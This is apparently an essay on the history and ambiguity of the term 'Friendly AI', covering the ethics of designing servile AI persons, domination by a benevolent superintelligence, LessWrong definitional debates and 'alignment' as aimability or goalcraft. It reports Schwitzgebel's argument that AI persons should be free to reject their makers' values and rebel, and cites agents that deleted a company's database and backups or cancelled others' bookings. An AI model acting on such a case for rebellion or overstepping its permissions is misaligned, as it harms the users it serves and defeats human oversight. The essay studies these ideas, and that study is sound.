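The philosopher Steve Petersen defends the opposite view. His paper *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) argues that it could be permissible to design robots that are as intelligent as we are and want to serve human ends. A later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, develops the argument with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, that makes a person from metal or flesh at the push of a button, with any inborn desires you like.

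One button on Petersen's Person-o-Matic makes a person who gets great pleasure from making other people happy. Such a person is fairly close to a Friendly AI with feelings. Petersen imagines that natural selection produces humans like this in the distant future. It would not be wrong to give birth to one. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule copy of such a human, and he finds it hard to see why making the copy would be wrong if giving birth was not.

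The comparison shows that the copy's life is as good and as free as the original's, but not that the two makers behaved equally well. A man who trips and falls against you may leave the same bruise as a man who pushes you, but only the second has wronged you. Petersen could reply that the analogy fails because nothing bad has happened to the copy.

Another button makes a person who loves doing laundry. Immanuel Kant held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Petersen answers that people who benefit from the launderer's work don't do this, because the launderer is pursuing its own goal. He also thinks we would have obligations toward it. If everyone stopped wearing clothes, we would have to give it dirty clothes to wash anyway. If it thought the matter over and no longer wanted to do laundry, making it continue would be wrong.

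The last condition is awkward for a Friendly AI, because its designers want to be sure that it will never stop caring about people, even after reflecting at great length. Petersen allows that a robot launderer might be about as unlikely to give up laundry as we are to give up eating and sex, but he still thinks it would have to be free to do so. Few people would want a superintelligence to be free to stop caring whether humans survive.

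Petersen also argues that making the launderer does not harm it, because it could not have been a sculptor instead. A machine with a sculptor's desires would have been somebody else. If we could make only one of them, it might be better to make the sculptor, but making the launderer as well adds another worthwhile life. If it were wrong to add any life that fell short of the best, he argues, most people would have to stop having children.

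He is not entirely convinced by his own case, which sometimes strikes him as "ethically fishy". He gives that feeling little weight because people have so often reacted similarly to anyone unlike themselves.

### Klara and self-respect

Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, is an "Artificial Friend" devoted to the girl she looks after. She has no idea that she matters as much as the girl does. She would gladly die to make the girl's life slightly better, and she is content when she ends up in a junkyard. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, calls creating someone like her an atrocity, though a pleasant one.

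In 2020 Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed a "Self-Respect Design Policy". If an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a human, the policy requires its designers to give it a proper appreciation of its own value. Schwitzgebel uses the policy to argue against AI persons that are both "safe", meaning people can rely on them not to act against human interests, and "aligned", meaning their goals match human goals. Such an AI would not rebel, however badly people treated it. He thinks any person should be able to reject its makers' values and rebel against oppression, so no AI person should be safe and aligned.

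He defends the value of self-respect with a comparison. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and think they all deserve respect. It would be strange to change your mind about one of them when you realized that passenger was you.

Schwitzgebel does not object to service or sacrifice as such. He describes Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s, likes the work, and rides his motorcycle through the desert on weekends. An AI could choose such a life and keep its self-respect, ideally after a long period of exploring its values, as humans have in childhood. But Cam would quit if conditions became bad enough, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody wanted it. A soldier who dies to save a child may be admirable, but dying to save the child's left hand would be a mistake, and a perfectly safe AI would have to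 make even that sacrifice.

Unlike Klara, a Friendly AI would refuse harmful orders and would not live for one owner. Whether it would die to save a child's hand depends on how it counted its own welfare. If it counted itself as one person among billions, it could judge that its life was worth more than the hand. If it gave its own welfare no weight, it would lack self-respect in the same way Klara does. Yudkowsky's 2001 description of an AI that gives itself no special place fits either possibility.

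The comparison with King doesn't settle the question, because King demanded justice for a group that included himself. In that respect he was more like the self-respecting AI that Schwitzgebel wants than like a selfless machine.

Yudkowsky considered the ethics of making a selfless mind only in a footnote. He thought it might be acceptable to create a self-sacrificing person if his motives were pure and he would be willing to become that person himself. He also thought an exploitative attitude toward such a person's goals might count as child abuse. The condition about willingness would rule out a slaveholder who would never trade places with his slaves. But being willing to sacrifice yourself doesn't give you the right to create someone else who will, just as a soldier's choice to die for his country doesn't give him the right to raise a child to want nothing else.

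Petersen might answer that Klara would rather exist than not. Schwitzgebel replies with the case of two parents who have a child, planning to give it a happy life and then painlessly kill it at nine to save money. The child would not have existed otherwise and might still prefer its short life to none, but the parents clearly act wrongly. The case shows that giving someone a worthwhile life doesn't excuse everything their creators do, but not that giving someone generous desires is comparable to killing a child.

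Schwitzgebel would allow a safe superintelligence in two cases. Designers may make an AI safe and aligned if they know that it lacks humanlike moral standing, which would permit the nonsentient machine that Yudkowsky preferred. He would also set the policy aside if all of humanity were at risk and only a safe, aligned AI person could save it. The Singularity Institute thought the danger was roughly that great, so much of its disagreement with him would be about the facts. He also admits that his argument will not persuade a classical utilitarian, who judges actions by pleasure and suffering and may see little wrong with a world full of happy servants.

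### Friendly masters

While Schwitzgebel worries about how we might treat the AI, Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, worries about its effect on us. He begins with Minsky's remark in 1970 that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that a Friendly superintelligence would put humanity in the position of a pet merely by existing, however kindly it treated us.

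His argument depends on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A slave whose master never interferes is still a slave, because the master could change his mind at any time.

Suppose Anna's AI became a superintelligence and used its abilities only to keep the villagers healthy. The villagers could then do whatever they liked, but only because the AI allowed it. Sparrow compares such a machine to a benevolent dictator. The machine might consult people and follow their wishes, but citizens are free under a government only if they can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. We would also fail what Pettit calls the "eyeball test", because we could not look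 the machine in the eye as an equal.

The Gandhi argument shows only that the AI would not want to harm us, but Sparrow thinks our freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would be genuinely intelligent. Permanently fixing its idea of our interests would also be dangerous, because the idea might be wrong. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should stop the research that might lead to it.

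*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) applies this reasoning to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our lives, and we could not remove God from power or look God in the eye as equals. If domination is reason enough not to want a Friendly superintelligence, it seems to be reason enough not to want God to exist. People who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject part of Sparrow's argument or find a relevant difference between God and such an AI.

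The two cases may differ because people would have chosen to build the AI, while nobody would be responsible for creating God. An atheist might also accept the conclusion and be glad that there is no God. Luck has a stronger reply to the claim that a machine with fixed good desires would not be genuinely intelligent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent or less free to act.

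Sparrow is right that kindness and freedom are different goods, and a definition of Friendliness based on benefit can easily overlook freedom. Yudkowsky left some room for freedom in 2004, when he hoped that people would outgrow the AI's first arrangements and vote directly. But on Pettit's account, voting would make them free only if they could enforce the result. Domination is a serious reason not to build a superintelligence if nobody needs to build one, but if somebody is going to build one anyway, a Friendly master is much better than a paperclip maximizer.

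The AI could be both slave and master. Many Ottoman grand viziers were legally the sultan's slaves while they governed his empire. Reducing the AI's servitude tends to increase the danger of its power, and vice versa. An AI with the self-respect to rebel would be a more dangerous master, while making it incapable of turning against us would enslave it more completely. A nonsentient superintelligence would avoid the charge of slavery, but people would still live under its power.

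Companies' rules for their chatbots also distinguish helpfulness from obedience. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, asks them to serve what people value. The October 2026 revision treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, within limits set by OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be helpful without valuing obedience for its own sake. Both documents also require the models to accept human oversight, so the AIs they describe are less independent than the one Yudkowsky compared to King.

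## How the technical sense itself stayed ambiguous

People who argued about Friendly AI on LessWrong disagreed about which machines the term covered, even though by 2009 few of them expected a charming, affectionate or obedient machine. Some writers gave the term two meanings in a single paper.

### The AI that flips a coin

An early version of the article on LessWrong's wiki defined a Friendly AI as an AGI with a positive rather than negative effect on humanity. On 1 November 2009 an editor who signed as Anonym objected that an AI could meet this definition by luck. Anonym wanted the definition to require a design that made good effects very probable. Zack M. Davis agreed and changed the article, but Vladimir Nesov changed it back. Nesov thought nobody could build such an AI by luck, but called this "a conclusion down the road, not definition".

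On 8 May 2010 Anonym returned with an example. An AI's first act is to flip a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI destroys humanity, and if it lands tails, the AI solves an outstanding mathematical conjecture. Either way, the AI then destroys itself. By the wiki's definition, this AI is Friendly whenever the coin lands tails. Anonym saw no point in a term that could cover a machine with an even chance of killing everyone.

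Nesov replied the same day that you judge a system as a whole by what you expect from it, not by what happened afterwards, so the AI is bad on balance before it flips the coin. Anonym answered that this conceded the point, because the article mentioned only effects, not expectations. Nesov called the wording a simplification and told Anonym to improve it, as long as the result was no harder to understand.

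Both editors rejected the coin-flipping AI, but their reasons can conflict. Suppose that destroying humanity counts as −100 and solving the conjecture as +1. The expected result is the average of the two, weighted by their chances: half of −100 plus half of +1, or −49.5. Nesov's talk of what is bad "on the net" suggests looking at this figure. Anonym wanted a good result to be very likely, which is a different test. Two more machines show the difference, if we take "very likely" to mean at least 99%:

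| Machine | Good actual result? | Good expected result? | Good result very likely by design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances of −100 and +1 (the coin-flipping AI) | Only if tails | No (−49.5) | No (50%) |
| Even chances of −100 and +200 (tails cures every disease) | Only if tails | Yes (+50) | No (50%) |
| A 99.5% chance of +0.1 (better train timetables) and a 0.5% chance of −100 | Almost always | No (about −0.4) | Yes (99.5%) |

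Hardly anyone would call the machine in the middle row Friendly, since it risks everyone's life on a coin flip. The timetable machine passes Anonym's test, but it takes a 1 in 200 risk of extinction to keep trains on time. A careful definition would therefore have to account for both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

It would also have to settle whose expectations count. The coin's odds are part of the machine, but most uncertainty about an AI comes from people not knowing what they have built. A team might build a paperclip maximizer and sincerely believe it was 99% likely to benefit everyone. Anonym's phrase "by virtue of its design" excludes this machine only if the probability is the one someone who fully understood the code would give.

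Nesov had a good reason to keep design out of the definition, though. Some people think AIs will turn out well without special effort. They may be badly wrong, but that is a factual claim, and a definition shouldn't rule it out.

The same ambiguity made a warning by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sound like a contradiction. In 2012 he criticized the Singularity Institute's plans. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he argued that any AGI set to maximize a "Friendly" utility function would be "extraordinarily dangerous". (A utility function gives each possible outcome a number according to how strongly the AI prefers it.) Karnofsky meant a function that its designers believed to be Friendly. The warning contradicts itself only if "Friendly" means that the AI really does benefit people. Even if the institute had an argument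 it thought airtight and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unFriendly AI's at more than 90%.

Karnofsky quoted the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, who had compared such arguments to proofs in cryptography, where experts still find security proofs that are wrong or that prove the wrong thing. One reader replied that an attempt at Friendliness might fail, but that not trying would almost certainly produce an unFriendly AI. Another called the result of such an attempt a "wannabe-FAI". The new term was useful because the 2001 glossary had distinguished an AI designed to be Friendly from one that is Friendly at the moment, but had given both the same name.

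### A utopia or merely no doomsday

Nesov had another reason for rejecting the coin-flipping AI. Even if the coin landed tails, solving a conjecture would be far from the best thing an AI could do with the world. Other writers required much less of a Friendly AI.

In his May 2012 post, ChrisHallquist quoted a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on "Oracle AI", a proposed AI that only answers questions. They defined Friendly AI as "AI systems designed to be of low risk". They also argued that anyone who could design a friendly Oracle could most likely design a friendly AI that didn't need to be restricted to answering questions. Hallquist pointed out that this doesn't follow if "friendly" means low-risk. A caged tiger is low-risk too, but that doesn't help anyone make a tiger that is safe without a cage. The argument works only if "friendly" means that the AI's goals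 make it safe.

Armstrong replied in the comments that they had meant an AI with a utility function. He had written "low risk" because he thought the challenge was to get a superintelligence that people would survive, and that "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that".

Hallquist then read a post that Yudkowsky had written five years earlier, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", and thought it explained the confusion. He set out his diagnosis in *I think I've found the source of what's been bugging me about "Friendly AI"*. Yudkowsky had divided genies into three kinds:

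- genies that can be trusted with the request "I wish for you to do what I should wish for";
- genies that make every wish dangerous;
- genies with little power or intelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument used an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome you describe. In his example, your elderly mother is in a burning building, and you tell the device to get her as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You want her to be alive, unburned, not terrified and able to see her family, and you may lose anything you forget to mention. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

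If that is true of powerful AIs, they will sacrifice any important human value they lack, so a safe AI must have all such values. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky similarly warned that strong optimization for only some humane values does not imply a good outcome overall. An AI with all the important values and enough power would presumably create a wonderful future. Anyone who accepts this argument has little reason to distinguish machines that don't destroy us from machines that create a utopia, because they would be the same machines.

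Hallquist was not convinced, though he agreed that people understand their own values poorly and that nobody is qualified to design a utopia. But people can recognize many improvements and many disasters, and he thought designers might one day build an AI that understood human values only about as well as people do. Such an AI might be safe without being able to design a utopia. He proposed calling the two ideas "utopia AI" and "safe AI".

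An AI might invent a drug that cures sleeping sickness, send the instructions to health ministries and then switch itself off. It would meet the standard of *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which required only that an AI's actions be beneficial on the whole. It would also be safe, but it would not be a utopia AI, because it would leave war, poverty and every other disease as they were.

Yudkowsky could reply that if this AI is weak, it is one of the genies that aren't very powerful, and it is safe for that reason. If it is powerful, the instruction is a dangerous wish, because killing every patient would also end the disease, and "then stop" doesn't specify whether the AI should first make sure nobody can ever bring the disease back. Designers who could get a superintelligence to cure the disease and stop as they intended would already have solved much of the problem.

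This is a good reason to think the machine would be hard to build, but not a reason to think "safe" and "utopian" mean the same thing. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys". People who doubt Yudkowsky's view need separate words to argue with him about it.

Yudkowsky described an outcome between utopia and doomsday. In one of his stories, an AI remakes the world but leaves out some human value, perhaps the one that makes people prefer their existing partners to better new ones. He commented that he would probably press a button to swap our world for that one, because people are dying now and the swap would allow more time to work on "FAI 2.0". Giles, a reader who quoted this comment in the 2012 discussion, added that it didn't imply that the AI counted as "Friendly". Yudkowsky didn't expect such outcomes in practice, because he thought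 most programmers who made that kind of mistake would get everyone killed.

Yudkowsky later planned for safety and the ideal future separately. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as a goal to give a very advanced AI only if you are "extremely confident" that you can align it on complicated targets. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who expected AGI within about 20 years would be wiser to plan for an AI with one relatively simple task that would remove the immediate danger. Such an AI is much closer to the one that cures sleeping sickness than to a utopia AI.

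Current AI agents fit only loosely into Yudkowsky's classification of genies. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes one that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got someone into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. These agents can't safely be given every wish, but not every wish leads to disaster. Yudkowsky could count them as not very powerful, so they don't refute his claim about superintelligence. They do show that an AI can be useful but unreliable without bringing about either utopia or doomsday.

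Hallquist had hoped that a forthcoming article by Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom would settle what "Friendly AI" meant. Muehlhauser told him it was too short for that, and the published article did leave the meaning unsettled. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) says that a Friendly AI might let us "not only avert catastrophe" but also do "enormous good". It gives no name to an AI that did only one of these.

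### Everyone's goal or Yudkowsky's design

Kaj Sotala, another participant in the 2012 discussion, replied to Hallquist with a list of quotations. In those from Yudkowsky, dated 2001 to 2011, "Friendly AI" was a general term for AI that turns out well. In other quotations, it seemed to mean the particular kind of AI that Yudkowsky proposed to build.

One of the writers Sotala quoted was Ben Goertzel, whose praise appears in the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI*. In a May 2002 essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) called Friendly AI "one particular approach" to giving machines morality and said his own ideas were rather different but aimed at roughly the same goal.

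Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how to arrange an AI's values. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's highest goal to be being good to humans, with everything else, including its own survival, serving that goal. Goertzel believed that minds naturally put their most abstract values at the top, and that kindness to one species was too specific for that position. He expected that an AI that rewrote itself would overturn such an arrangement, so he preferred to start it with more general values. He admitted that his theory of how minds work was only a hypothesis.

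Goertzel was arguing against "Friendly AI" if the term means Yudkowsky's arrangement, but he was proposing another way to build one if it means the goal they roughly shared. He had used the term for his own work two months before that essay, when he sent SL4 a draft section, headed "Friendly AI", about the AI he was designing (Goertzel 2002, *Novamente goal system*).

A 2006 essay by Goertzel, also on Sotala's list, uses the term in both senses. It first defines Friendly AI as powerful AIs that are "beneficent rather than malevolent or indifferent to humans", which is a goal. It then offers an "alternate approach" based on compassion, growth and choice, as though Friendly AI were a method. Goertzel may have meant that his goal was different too, since compassion and growth need not favor humans.

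Mark Waser criticized "Friendly AI" by name in "Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'", published in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). He meant Yudkowsky's design, including CEV, which he compared to climbing rocks without a rope. If the term had meant any AI that doesn't harm people, it would be hard to see how an alternative could be much safer.

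Waser objected that this design gives the AI no rights, and no goals apart from serving humanity. He wanted cooperation to be the AI's highest principle. Any being that had goals, could learn and accepted the principle would count as a moral equal, and could pursue whatever else it liked, including its own survival. Waser agreed that an AI would have to benefit humans and not harm them, because otherwise people could not live cooperatively with it. If his machine worked, it would be a Friendly AI by the opening definition of the 2001 book, even though he presented it as an alternative to Friendly AI.

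According to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), Waser argued in 2008 that Friendly AI was essentially inevitable because greater intelligence leads to greater cooperation. By 2011 he was comparing the pursuit of Friendly AI to insanity. He may not have changed his mind, since he could consistently believe that intelligent machines will treat people well and that Yudkowsky's plan for making them do so is reckless.

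Goertzel and Pitt remarked that nobody had specified precisely what "Friendly AI" meant. They doubted that anyone could guarantee a Friendly AI, and aimed for systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". If an AI is Friendly only when its design makes a good outcome very probable, that phrase means a good chance of getting an AI that is very likely to turn out well. They probably used "Friendly" to mean just that the AI would turn out well, so their use of the term was ambiguous in the same way as in the case of the coin-flipping AI.

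One version of the wiki's article acknowledged this ambiguity. It gave "Friendly AI" a general meaning, any AGI with a positive effect on humanity, and a specific one, the designs that Yudkowsky thought were the only ones likely to have such an effect. A later editor replaced this with a remark that people often associate the term with Yudkowsky's proposals. The earlier version was more useful because it made clear that an argument against CEV is not automatically an argument against beneficial AI.

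### Does a Nanny AI count?

Goertzel had also suggested building an "AI Nanny", which an archived version of Wikipedia's article describes as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would protect humanity from dangers such as nanotechnology and hold back other advanced AIs until people had solved the safety problems.

Hallquist noticed that a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon seemed to treat Nanny AI and Friendly AI as different things. They defined a Friendly AI as one with "a stable, desirable utility function", and he asked why a Nanny AI couldn't have one. Muehlhauser answered that he and Salamon had called Nanny AI possibly "FAI-complete", and that it was therefore "really full-blown Friendly AI", even if it didn't sound like it in Goertzel's description.

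Hallquist objected that this ran two claims together:

1. If you can build a Nanny AI, you can build a Friendly AI.
2. If you have built a Nanny AI, you have built a Friendly AI.

The paper said only that building a Nanny AI might require solving all the problems of Friendly AI, which supports just the first claim. A company that can build an airliner can also build a glider, but an airliner isn't a glider. Hallquist was right about the logic. Another reader, shokwave, interpreted the paper more simply, as meaning that some Nanny AIs would be Friendly and others would not.

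Whether a successful Nanny AI counts as Friendly depends on the definition. It would be a safe AI in Hallquist's sense, but not a utopia AI, because its job is to postpone the big decisions. It would follow Yudkowsky's design only if its makers had based its goals on CEV. Hallquist worried that people who shifted between broad and narrow definitions could end up favoring the narrow approach without hearing an argument for it. Almost everyone wants an AI that benefits humanity, but rejecting Goertzel's Nanny AI on that basis requires an argument that it wouldn't benefit humanity.

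### Agreeing before knowing what it means

Phil Goetz thought Hallquist's post was great but "naively optimistic", because it treated the vagueness as an accident. He thought the term was meant to get people to agree that Friendly AI was a good thing before they knew what it meant.

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson analyzed a similar technique in his 1938 article "Persuasive Definitions". Many words both describe something and express approval or disapproval of it. A persuasive definition changes what such a word describes but keeps the feeling attached to it, so that people's approval moves to something new. In Stevenson's example, people admire "culture", meaning wide reading and a knowledge of the arts. A speaker tells them that culture really means imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they begin to admire imaginative people and think less of those who are merely well-read.

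"Friendly AI" partly fits Stevenson's description. Yudkowsky applied a word people like to an unfamiliar idea, which in 2004 became acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Readers who approve of friendliness may extend that approval to the idea without examining it. But Stevenson's speaker presents the new meaning as the real one, while Yudkowsky capitalized the word to warn readers that he had changed its meaning. Goetz's complaint also differs slightly from Stevenson's description, since he accused people of winning approval for a word without defining it.

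A reader called fubarobfusco answered Goetz by comparing Friendly AI to quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. Quicksort's code is a complete description of what "quicksort" means. Someone who hasn't yet invented quicksort can't say exactly what it is, but can say that a fast way to sort lists would be useful. Similarly, anyone who knew in full detail what "Friendly AI" meant would already have the code for one.

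Goetz replied that in that case Yudkowsky could not meaningfully say he wanted to figure out how to build a Friendly AI, because he would either already know how or not know what he was talking about. Goetz thought the term corresponded to what you want from quicksort rather than to quicksort itself. Another reader, gwern, joked that fubarobfusco seemed to have proved that finding a solution is as easy as checking one.

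In response, fubarobfusco agreed that knowing some of what you want from a program differs from having the program, and gave the halting problem as another example. The problem is to find a general method for predicting whether a given program will stop. Before Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, people could have set out to find one and known exactly what its answers should look like.

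This is a sound defense of naming a goal before you can reach it. Doctors talked about a cure for tuberculosis long before they had one, and Yudkowsky had also kept the goal separate from the method in 2004. But the comparison with sorting is weaker than it seems, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is and anyone can check whether a list is sorted. With Friendly AI, people disagreed about the goal as well as the method.

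People disagreed more about what would count as a Friendly AI than about what wouldn't. When one reader suggested that people would know a Friendly AI when they saw one, David Gerard replied that they might know when something *wasn't* Friendly, which is not the same. He added that even humans aren't human-friendly, or there would be no danger of their creating an unFriendly AI. Because people disagree less about what isn't Friendly, "safe AI" is a clearer goal than "utopia AI".

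Goetz offered no evidence about anyone's motives, and Yudkowsky probably wasn't trying to stop people from thinking about what Friendliness means, since he wrote hundreds of pages on it. Goetz was more persuasive about the word's effect, because a critic of "Friendly AI" sounds opposed to kindness. Waser and Karnofsky both put "Friendly" in quotation marks, perhaps for this reason. Goertzel handled the danger better in his 2002 essay. He predicted that an AI with the values he preferred would be a positive force in the universe, and explained that by "positive" he meant "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system".

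### Whether "alignment" has the same problem

"Alignment" sounds less warm than "Friendly", but people disagree about its meaning too. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, by the LessWrong writer Roko, divides it into two ideas. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing the AI goals that would lead to the best outcomes. Respondents to Roko's Twitter polls split fairly evenly between the two definitions.

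Roko considered CEV the founding work of goalcraft, but thought nearly all technical research on alignment was about aimability. Researchers can make measurable progress on aimability and publish it, and he feared they would neglect the choice of goals partly because they had no word for it. He compared "alignment" to a field called "Gud Car Studies" that lumped engine designers together with people who write navigation software.

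Some researchers use "alignment" mainly to mean aimability. *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* treats most of the problem as how to point a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than what to point it at. By contrast, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* includes in its definition of a solution being able to obtain a significant portion of the benefits that superintelligent AI could bring, which is more than control but less than utopia.

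"Alignment" has therefore inherited an altered form of the ambiguity between safety and an ideal future. Goalcraft corresponds fairly well to Hallquist's utopia AI, but aimability differs from safety, because someone who wanted doomsday could use a perfectly aimable AI to cause it. The AI that cures sleeping sickness is completely aligned in the sense of aimability if its developers wanted only that, even though it leaves almost everything undone by the standard of goalcraft.

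Roko's two parts are also harder to separate than an engine and a map. If you ask an AI to get your mother out of a burning building, you intend her to come out alive, unhurt and preferably not terrified. Even when the task is small, an AI has to understand and respect many of your values before it can do what you intend. Yudkowsky's argument about wishes therefore applies to aimability too, although an AI could rescue your mother without knowing what the best possible future would be.

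Writers still disagree about how much of human morality a safe AI needs. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If an AI is safe only when its motives match ours almost perfectly, designers can't make it safe without most of what a utopia AI would need. If a rougher match is enough, they could build safe AIs first and leave people to debate the ideal future.
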